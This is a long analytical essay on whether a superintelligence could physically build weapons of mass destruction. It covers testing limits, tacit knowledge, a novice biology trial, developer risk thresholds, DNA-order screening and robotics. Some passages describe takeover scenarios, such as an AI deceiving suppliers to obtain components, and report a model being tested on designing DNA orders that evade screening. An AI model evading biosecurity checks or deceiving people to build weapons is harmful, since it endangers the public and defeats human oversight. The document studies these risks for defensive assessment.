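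How few depends partly on how reliable the weapon has to be. Suppose a designer has no evidence except a series of independent tests, all successful. To show with 95% confidence that a device works at least a fraction *r* of the time, the designer needs *n* successes, where

*r*^*n* ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon is at least 50% reliable takes 5 successful tests with no failures. Showing 90% reliability takes 29, and 99% takes 299. Theory and tests of individual parts can reduce these numbers. An attacker who could try repeatedly might accept 50% reliability, while a plan that had to succeed everywhere at the first attempt would need a much higher standard.

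### Chaos and the limits of prediction

More intelligence helps surprisingly little in forecasting a chaotic system. If an error doubles at regular intervals, improving the starting measurements by a factor of *m* extends a useful forecast by only

extra time = doubling time × log₂ *m*

If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate add about 10 days of useful forecasts, and measurements a million times more accurate add about 20. The real atmosphere is harder to forecast than this example, because errors in its small-scale motions grow faster than errors in large weather systems.

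Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use this kind of reasoning to argue that some tasks have a low ceiling for any intelligence. They write that weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. That limit has since moved. GenCast, a machine-learning model Google DeepMind published in December 2024, outperformed the leading conventional system on most measures up to 15 days ahead. But GenCast forecasts probabilities, and a few extra days is roughly the improvement one would expect from the logarithm.

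Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They accept that the average behaviour of a chaotic system is often predictable even when its details are not. Nobody can forecast every swirl of burning fuel in a car engine, for example, but the engine delivers steady power. But averages become unreliable if the system's general pattern changes unpredictably or if it can settle into several patterns.

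Readers replied that intelligence is useful for more than prediction. An expert pinball player keeps the ball where the next shot is manageable, without trying to forecast its whole path. A planner could likewise choose a plan that does not depend on anything unpredictable. Others thought small nudges might steer a chaotic system, because such systems are so sensitive to small changes. One reader objected that steering requires continued contact and control, and that opponents who react quickly can cancel a small nudge with much less intelligence than planning it required.

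This makes chaos a weak reason to doubt that someone can design a working device, because good designers try to make the result insensitive to small variations. It is a stronger reason to doubt the accuracy of long-range forecasts of what happens after someone uses the weapon, when the weather and other people's decisions affect the outcome.

### How much time faster thinking saves

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes asking how much each further increase in intelligence helps with a particular task. He thinks physical limits rule out solving everything within days, but finds it equally implausible that superior intelligence would add very little. The returns diminish when something else is scarce, just as extra pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. But a new technique can loosen the limit, for example by letting biologists learn from cells in a dish what used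 to require live animals.

Suppose a weapons programme would take people ten years, with six years of thinking and four of physical work, and that the two do not overlap. If thinking becomes *s* times faster and the physical work *k* times shorter, the programme takes

*T* = 6/*s* + 4/*k*

years. Thinking 100 times faster reduces the six years to 0.06, about three weeks. The four years of physical work remain, so the total is 4.06 years. If better reasoning also halves the physical work, the total falls to 2.06 years.

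| Thinking speed | Physical work unchanged | Physical work halved | Physical work cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 4.60 years | 2.60 years | 1.00 year |
| 100 times human | 4.06 years | 2.06 years | 0.46 years |
| Infinitely fast | 4.00 years | 2.00 years | 0.40 years |

The result depends mostly on the assumption about physical work. Going from 100 times human speed to infinite speed saves only three weeks, while halving the physical work saves two years. People who disagree about how fast a superintelligence could design a weapon therefore need to discuss *k* much more than *s*.

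A better designer could raise *k* by choosing more informative tests, or by running several at once. Parallel tests help only if the designer does not need the result of one to plan the next. The physical work could also grow, because an AI might choose a much more ambitious weapon than people would have attempted, and a design farther from existing data needs more tests.

Amodei expects roughly a tenfold acceleration in biology, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. To finish the example programme ten times faster, a system thinking at 100 times human speed would have to cut the physical work from 4 years to 0.94 years. Amodei thinks reductions of this size are possible in biology because many important discoveries depended more on ingenuity than on large budgets, and because scientists could pursue many of them at the same time. He is very sceptical that biology could make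 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments have unavoidable delays and scientists must repeat them a minimum number of times.

Amodei's estimate does not transfer directly to weapons. A field can advance ten times faster if scientists make ten independent discoveries in parallel, even if each takes as long as before. A weapons programme needs one particular device to work, so unrelated projects do not shorten it. However, large effects are easier to test than small ones. Amodei notes that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, much faster than usual, and he thinks about two months would have been enough.

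### AI designs that worked when people built them

Protein design gives some of the clearest evidence on how many AI designs must be physically tested to find one that works. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025), Martin Pacesa and colleagues used AI to design small proteins that attach to chosen targets. Depending on the target, 10% to 100% of the designs they tested worked, averaging about 46%. Earlier methods often required laboratories to screen thousands of candidates.

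The company Chai Discovery reported in the same year that its Chai-2 model had designed antibodies for 52 targets, with at most 20 designs for each. In a single round of tests, about 16% of the designs attached to their targets, and half of the targets had at least one success. If each design had an independent 16% chance of attaching, 20 designs would produce at least one success for about 97% of targets. The actual figure of 50% suggests that the failures were concentrated in particular targets, so making more designs of the same kind might not have helped with those.

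Both systems depended on earlier experiments, because they build on models trained on protein structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century. The tests were also cheap, and small enough that one plate can hold dozens of samples. Few of these advantages would apply to a large device or to a material that nobody has studied.

A useful drug must also do more than attach to its target. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a drug candidate for a lung disease in about 18 months, and says that it made and tested fewer than 80 molecules. The company chose the candidate in early 2021, and the results of a 71-patient trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Physical testing had by then taken more than twice as long as the design. Patients on the highest dose had better lung function after 12 weeks than those on a placebo, but the trial was too small to establish that the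 drug works.

In June 2024, the engineering company LEAP 71 fired a small rocket engine designed by its software, an example close to the rocket that Lee's readers discussed. The company says that the engine worked at the first attempt after a design process of less than two weeks. But the software contains physical models and engineering rules that people developed from earlier engines, and a single engine running briefly on a test stand is much simpler than a complete rocket.

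### Molecular nanotechnology

Designing by thought alone would be hardest in molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build things molecule by molecule. Nobody has built such a system, so there are no test results for calibrating a simulation. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine, possibly small enough for a desktop, that would turn simple molecules such as propane into large products with atomic precision. If one such factory could build another, the number of factories could grow quickly.

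Yudkowsky used this idea in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* as a "lower bound" on how a superintelligence could kill everyone. In his scenario, protein-based machines build stronger ones from diamondoid, a stiff material similar to diamond. These "diamondoid bacteria" copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and attack at a set time. Diamondoid is attractive because it has a dense network of strong bonds, whereas weaker forces hold parts of a folded protein in shape. But proteins owe much of their usefulness to flexibility, so greater stiffness is not always an advantage.

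*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters in which Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, debated whether such machines could work. Smalley argued that a machine could not place individual atoms, because its "fingers" would be too fat for the space and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole reactive molecules in the right position so that they reacted by ordinary chemistry, much as enzymes do.

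Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that a machine working in water could not make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler then explained that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers and conveyors would bring the molecules together without a liquid, and precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley wrote back that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that he had seen no convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would be reliable.

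Smalley's claim about water was too broad, because chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with very little water. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) quotes Drexler as saying that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim. But the weakness of this objection does not make Drexler's factories feasible. Only laboratory experiments could settle the two men's disagreement about the list of reliable reactions, and neither offered one that did.

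*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) is mainly about a later attempt to do such experiments. In it, titotal, a computational physicist, describes simulations of a tool meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one study, the version with a germanium tip failed in four out of five simulated attempts because the atoms came away again with the tool, and the silicon version failed every time. A later simulation found that the germanium tool always worked, but titotal doubts this result. The two germanium results show how much a prediction can depend on the method when there is no experiment to compare it with.

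Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team in the collaboration. His group spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few poor images of the surface, so they couldn't have seen whether they had placed an atom correctly. Diamond surfaces were hard to prepare, and the microscope's tip was slow to repair when it lost its shape. The group had more success after switching to silicon. The collaboration hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030, but titotal found little sign of further work on diamond after 2013 and guesses that, at the current rate of research, nanofactories are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all.

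Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the relevant question is whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years, not how fast human research is moving now. He thought it about 80% likely that a diamondoid nanofactory is physically possible, while titotal put the probability at 0 to 10%. Both thought it at least 95% likely that some self-replicating machine could be more impressive than natural microbes if it could use any material, although titotal had no idea how much more impressive. Kokotajlo guessed at a 50% chance of a very powerful nanofactory of some kind, and only a 5% chance that it would be made of diamondoid. He admitted that he had more or less made up the 50%, and said the same of titotal's numbers.

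They also disagreed about what would slow the work down. Kokotajlo thought it might be experimental data or computing power, while titotal thought experiments would limit a secret project, because human laboratories work at human speed and an automated laboratory would take years to build. Kokotajlo answered that he was not assuming secrecy, and that superintelligences with a whole nation obeying them could build the laboratory in a year or two. That answer depends on people and equipment outside the design process, and titotal objected that some of those people would warn others.

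The chance that AI systems can finish the work can depend heavily on which input limits progress. Suppose the remaining work requires between 1 and 100 million times the effort people have already made, and the true figure is equally likely to fall in each of the eight tenfold intervals in that range. If thinking is the limit and the AI systems multiply it by 10,000, they have a 50% chance of doing enough. If experiments are the limit and the systems can multiply them only tenfold, the chance is 12.5%.

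In a later discussion, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal stressed that the post examined one proposed method and did not claim to refute AI risk as a whole. Kokotajlo had already argued that if nanotechnology took superintelligences ten years or more, they would probably have better ways of taking over. A system with little time could choose a weapon closer to those that people have already tested. It would need fewer experiments, but it would lose the self-copying factory that was supposed to make manufacture easy.

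## Making the weapon: materials, skilled hands and supply controls

Even with a correct design, somebody still has to build the weapon. That takes materials that governments may restrict, equipment that few companies sell, and enough practical skill to notice when something is going wrong. Making a useful quantity is usually harder than making a sample, and a secret project has to do all of this without alerting anyone who could stop it. A superintelligence could help with each of these problems, but how much depends on the kind of weapon.

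### Materials, scale and secrecy

The main obstacle to making a nuclear weapon is obtaining its fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that releases the energy. Producing this material takes large, specialised plants. These accounted for about 84% of the Manhattan Project's spending, while the design laboratory at Los Alamos accounted for about 4%. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis adds other requirements, including processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a large construction project, and says the list is incomplete.

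International inspectors monitor fissile material in most countries, and exporting governments restrict the equipment for making it. An AI system without a plant to make fissile material would have to get it from a state that already had some. States can sometimes build weapons in secret. South Africa, which had its own uranium, built six nuclear weapons and disclosed them only in 1993, after dismantling them.

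The ingredients of chemical and biological weapons are less scarce, and many have ordinary uses in industry or medicine. Governments that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Living agents can multiply, so their maker can start with a small amount. For these weapons, skill and organisation are usually harder to get than materials.

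Producing larger quantities creates problems that don't appear when making a sample. If a chemical vessel becomes ten times larger in every dimension, it holds 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the surface area for releasing heat. Each square metre must then carry away ten times as much heat, so a reaction that is easy to control in a flask may be dangerous in a tank. Chemical engineers know how to handle this, and a superintelligence would know at least as much, but it usually takes better equipment and trials at intermediate sizes.

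Secrecy depends heavily on how many people take part. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance per year of exposing the project, by accident or on purpose. A team of *n* people then stays secret for *t* years with probability

0.99^(*nt*)

For 100 people over five years, that is about 0.7%, compared with about 60% for 10 people. Real projects take precautions, and their members' chances are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how much the number of people matters. But an AI that did the work of 90 of those 100 people could make a project much easier to hide, even if it made nobody more skilled.

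### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and by working alongside others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on historical records and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, people would, in an important though qualified sense, have "uninvented" the weapons. A later generation would have to partly reinvent them rather than simply copy them.

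The physicists of the Manhattan Project underestimated how much engineering the bomb would require. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for this engineering work.

The Soviet and British programmes took longer than the American one, which needed about three years, even though they had much better information to start from. The Soviet Union had detailed descriptions of an American bomb from its spies, and took four years from the start of its crash programme in 1945 to its first test. Britain, some of whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took more than five years after its decision in 1947. These dates fit the tacit-knowledge argument but do not prove it, because both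 countries also had to build plants to make their fissile material, and a shortage of plutonium would have delayed them however skilled they were.

Written records can omit knowledge needed to make a weapon. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads had lost the knowledge of how to make one of their materials. The agency had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost everyone with experience of the process had left. When engineers restarted production, they found that the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records might have omitted it, and a language model trained on them would then have had the same gap. The engineers eventually recovered the process by experiment, which suggests that missing knowledge of this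 kind causes delay and expense more often than it makes a weapon impossible.

The same argument has had more influence in the study of biological weapons. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examined past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success, because results also depended on how managers organised the work and whether people shared what they had learned. Her later book of the same name, which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet-era scientists, describes the work as slow and expensive, and says it rarely achieved the expected results however much a government invested. According to a *Book review* of it, the main problem is that an organisation that can't solve the problems its field has already solved will not solve new ones.

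Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert programmes restrict the spread of knowledge further, because people who aren't allowed to talk to one another can't learn from one another. A superintelligence could advise every isolated team at once and pass lessons between them without anyone learning who else was involved. But it could not make the teams follow its advice, and someone would still have to report accurately what had happened in the lab.

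### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult with thousands of followers, a lot of money and its own trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried to obtain all three kinds of weapon, so its attempts offer a rare chance to compare them within one organisation.

Aum Shinrikyo bought land in Australia, hoping to mine uranium for its nuclear weapons effort, but it never came close to having fissile material. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats both the nuclear and chemical projects as complex engineering efforts. The cult's biological programme was much larger. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls it the most extensive uncovered outside a government, yet its attempted attacks are not known to have killed anyone.

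The cult's chemical attacks in 1994 and 1995, the second on the Tokyo subway, killed more than 20 people and injured thousands. The cult had wanted to kill far more, and had built a plant to produce the agent by the ton. The plant never worked as intended, and the attackers in Tokyo used an impure batch made in a hurry.

Danzig, Sageman and Leighton investigated the cult's work in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), and drew further on accounts from key insiders for a second edition the following year. When the first edition came out, Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, explained the difference between the cult's biological and chemical programmes in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. That fits the cult's record in the laboratory, although its failed plant suggests that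 a recipe was not enough for large-scale production.

Both sides of the argument about AI can use this case. A wealthy group with several years and qualified staff fell far short of mass killing, so money and scientists are not enough. But the group still killed people, and Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade it. An AI adviser that could work out why an attempt had failed would be most useful to this kind of group, which keeps trying and making the same mistakes.

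### Whether the skill barrier is falling

The need for tacit skills can fall over time, because once a company sells a kit or machine that performs a difficult step, its customers no longer need to learn that step. The standard account of the danger, which Adalja (2015) describes in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* and has often presented in lectures, is that scientific progress has simplified the skills that sophisticated experiments once required. Adalja adds that biological weapons still require a lot of tacit knowledge. *Bioweapons proliferation* finds existing ideas about tacit knowledge inadequate for judging technologies that keep advancing and spreading.

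Forecasts based on falling barriers have sometimes been too confident. Adalja recalls that an American commission predicted in 2008 that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, by 2013. No large biological attack followed. But few people may have tried, so the failed forecast does not show that the barriers stayed high.

Unlike kits and textbooks, language models can coach. A novice can describe a problem, upload a photograph and ask what to do next, as an apprentice would ask a supervisor. If such coaching can replace years of working beside experts, the tacit-knowledge argument is much weaker.

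### A randomised trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product.

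The researchers gave participants a goal for each task and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but did not teach them the techniques. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

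| Measure | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| All three core tasks, experts' and forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, participants who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by only one person on the main measure, which is not statistically significant. Participants with language models did better at four of the five tasks, but the only statistically significant gap was in growing cells, among participants who attended regularly, and that was one of several comparisons. Those with language models also finished that task about six days sooner.

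Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and lower values, which would mean that the models made success less likely. The estimated probability that the models helped at all was 85.5%.

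If the gains multiplied, a 1.42-fold gain at each of three tasks would make success at all three about 2.9 times as likely. The estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The gains may not multiply because people who manage one difficult task tend to manage the others too.

The trial could easily have missed an important effect. Because the internet-only group rarely succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Participants with language models got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and in a longer trial some of that progress might have led to successes.

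One result counts against the tacit-knowledge argument. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, so watching someone do the work on video may be a fair substitute for a mentor.

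Participants with language models had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These are mistakes in explicit knowledge, the kind that better models are most likely to stop making. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology already make fewer. The trial therefore gives little reason to expect the same result from a model released in late 2026, let alone from a superintelligence.

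The study also provides little evidence about experts. Novices often could not tell when a model was wrong, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. An experienced biologist would notice more of the errors and ask better questions. However, the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and tested the tasks separately. A real project would have to obtain the materials, set up the laboratory and connect the steps, so even a participant who completed all three core tasks would have been far from making a weapon.

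### Developers' judgements about known and novel weapons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use an existing type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

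Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the stronger Claude Mythos 5.1 reaches the same conclusions, though it concludes "with some uncertainty" that the model lacks CB-2 capabilities.

The CB-1 judgement is a precaution. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes, so it applies the corresponding safeguards anyway. It took a similar position in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, when it could not rule out that the model would provide dangerous help. Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues. A company can reasonably restrict a model because it might help novices, even if a trial of that model finds no clear evidence that it does. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it began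 treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic bases the CB-2 judgement largely on experts who try to plan attacks with a version of the model without safeguards. They rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The experts said the model was strong at logistics and reviewing literature, but rarely produced new ideas, made some errors of a factor of ten or more, and gave optimistic plans until somebody challenged it. Users with expertise caught more of these errors than other users did, which is consistent with the novices'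 difficulties in the trial.

A separate exercise suggests that models already replace some expertise in planning. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included a plant disease specialist. The graders could not reliably identify these two teams, and the best team of generalists beat one of them on every measure. But nobody tested whether the plans would work. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a weapon with the model's help, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the practical steps.

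Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Its system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes a later exercise in which teams worked with the model for 16 hours. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to do the same work without it, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, and thezvi agrees, but objects that nobody outside the company knows which result would have changed its conclusion.

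That objection is fair, especially since Anthropic also changed the wording of CB-2 during the year, which it calls a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older version covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the newer one covers models that can stand in for a world-leading specialist. A model that falls short of the newer standard could still be very useful to a competent team.

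Competent teams may be a greater concern than novices, because trained scientists already have much of the skill that the novices lacked. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says that the public version of Anthropic's newest model blocks most biology research tasks, and that organisations can apply for fuller access. Such filters limit what people can get from a model, but they would not restrain a superintelligence that was trying to make a weapon itself.

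### Automated laboratories and suppliers

Automated laboratories could remove the need for skilled hands. Customers send instructions over the internet, and robots carry out the experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had planned more than 36,000 small experiments in such a laboratory and reduced the cost of making a protein by 40%. People still loaded the materials and supervised the equipment, but the difficulties with manual technique that participants had in the trial by Hong and colleagues would not have mattered.

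A customer can also avoid learning the skill by hiring contract manufacturers, whose experienced workers make chemicals, DNA or machine parts to order. In Yudkowsky's scenario in *AGI Ruin*, the AI starts by ordering its first components from commercial laboratories and getting an unsuspecting person to combine them.

Both routes involve a company that can refuse the work. Many DNA suppliers check who the customer is and compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences. Automated laboratories could run similar checks, since they receive the full instructions and can keep a record of them. These checks are incomplete because some firms do not carry them out and each firm normally sees only its own orders. Stronger rules would require all suppliers to screen orders and give them a way to compare suspicious requests.

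AI can also help people evade the checks. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA orders that would pass screening and still function, and the model met every criterion for one of ten targets. Anthropic doubts that the score means much, because its automatic grading can pass designs that would not work and reject some that would. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software missed many proteins that AI had redesigned. After the developers updated their software, it caught most of them.

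A superintelligence would presumably be much better at this than Mythos 5.1. It might pose as an ordinary research company, or choose a design that resembles nothing on any list. But an unfamiliar design would need more experiments, and each experiment would require another order that somebody might question. The system would have to deceive many suppliers throughout the work, and a single alert supplier could start an investigation.

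A superintelligence could avoid the suppliers by running its own laboratory, but it would first have to buy or build the equipment, then keep it stocked and repaired. Existing automated laboratories depend on people for much of that work. Their robots handle standard containers in known positions, and a technician comes when something spills or jams.

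## Why capable robots are hard to build

Most people would find it easy to clear a jam in an automated laboratory. A technician sees that a tube has tipped over, reaches between two machines, feels that the cap is loose and tightens it. A language model can describe each step, but few robots could carry out all of them in an unfamiliar room.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at marking each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

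Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and feel effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he argued that it seems difficult only because people are still bad at it.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the claim. He says researchers focus on tasks that are easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse, and ignore the many that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when deep learning suddenly made it much better, using ideas that mostly existed when Moravec's book came out. Narayanan therefore thinks the paradox gives false comfort about robots, since a similar breakthrough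 could happen in robotics at any time.

If he is right, the paradox describes past progress but can't be used to predict future progress. A more useful explanation for the gap is that physical practice takes more time and labour. A program can attempt a million mathematical problems and check the answers overnight, but a robot practising with a million glasses has to handle each one, and someone has to clear up those it breaks.

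### What makes physical work difficult

Robots probably lack touch more than any other sense. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

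Touch matters because contact forces change enormously over distances too small to see. To a first approximation, an object pushes back with a force

*F* = *kx*

where *k* is its stiffness and *x* is how far the finger presses into it. Suppose a robot's finger goes one millimetre too far. Against a sponge with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre, the extra force is 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple. Against a plastic part with a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre, it is 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag of rice. A video of the two mistakes would look almost the same.

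Simulators have the same problem, since a small error in a surface's position or friction can decide whether a part slides into place or jams. Robots do badly at this kind of work even in simulation. *X2Real* (2026) tested four robot control models on simulated tabletop tasks. Their success rates at plugging in a charger or driving a screw were often close to zero, although they completed some of the steps.

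Robots also have much less data to learn from than language models do. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 85,000 years to read that much text. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI reported that it had collected 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of physical manipulation data, a very large amount for the field. The comparison is rough because an hour of movement isn't equivalent to an hour of reading. Videos of people working are plentiful, but they don't record how much force people apply.

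Large models are also slow to react. When an object starts to slip, a person tightens their grip within about a tenth of a second. In the simulated tasks of *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), a typical attempt took between 3.6 and 10.4 minutes, depending on which general AI model controlled the robot, and the robot spent about 80% of that time waiting for the model. Engineers can partly hide the delay. In 2025, Physical Intelligence, a company that makes control software for many kinds of robot, published a method that lets a robot carry out actions already calculated while the model works out the next ones. This is fast enough for folding a towel but not for catching a falling bottle, which needs a faster controller.

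A robot that works away from a power socket needs a battery. The company Figure says its Figure 03 humanoid runs for about five hours on a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery, which holds about as much energy as a person gets from a day's food. Swapping batteries keeps a robot running in a warehouse, but it is harder to do on a mountainside or in a city without power.

Robots also wear out, and a worn gear doesn't heal as skin does, so someone has to replace it. Brooks says that nobody has made jointed robot fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. Most factory robots still use suction cups or a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. More intelligence could help engineers design a better hand, but they would still need to manufacture it and test how long it lasts.

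### How a model turns an instruction into movement

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that learns from many robots and tasks, then controls a robot without a separate program for each job, such as clearing a table. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes one of the most capable models.

1. Cameras supply current and recent images, and the robot's joints report their positions.
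2. A planning model breaks the request into smaller instructions, such as "pick up the plate".
3. A second model can draw a picture of what the scene should look like once the robot has done that step.
4. The main network combines the images, the instruction and the picture, and outputs a short sequence of arm and gripper movements.
5. The robot makes those movements, takes new images and repeats the process.

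Physical Intelligence also labels each training example with its speed and quality. A network trained without these labels on both good and bad examples of shirt folding may learn something in between. The labels let the network learn from failures too, and let engineers request fast, high-quality movements when they use it.

These models fail most often when something differs from their training. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many manipulation programs stop working when the camera angle is unfamiliar, which is a problem for a robot whose camera angle changes when it turns its head. The best overall result quoted in *X2Real* fell from 53.9% in familiar conditions to 34.3% in unfamiliar ones.

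### Small errors over long tasks

Physical jobs consist of many steps, and a small chance of failure at each one soon becomes a large chance of failing overall. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task with *n* steps succeeds with probability

*p*^*n*

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
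| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A robot that succeeds at 99% of its steps looks excellent in a short demonstration but fails most 100-step jobs. To finish ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, it has to fail about a tenth as often at each step.

The formula underestimates how often a robot will finish a task if it can notice and retry failed steps. Suppose the robot succeeds at 95% of steps and can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success. It then gets past 99.75% of steps, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 78%. This is one way better reasoning could make the same robot arm much more useful.

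But some mistakes are permanent. If a robot fails at 1% of steps and one failure in ten breaks something irreplaceable, it has about a 90% chance of finishing 100 steps, even with unlimited retries. Retries also help less when the cause of the failure remains, such as a gripper that is too wide for a gap.

Very high reliability is hard to demonstrate as well as to achieve. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), typical evaluations of robots use fewer than 15 trials at a time. Fourteen successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that a robot's success rate is above about 81%. Showing that it is above 99.9% with the same confidence would take almost 3,000 successes in a row.

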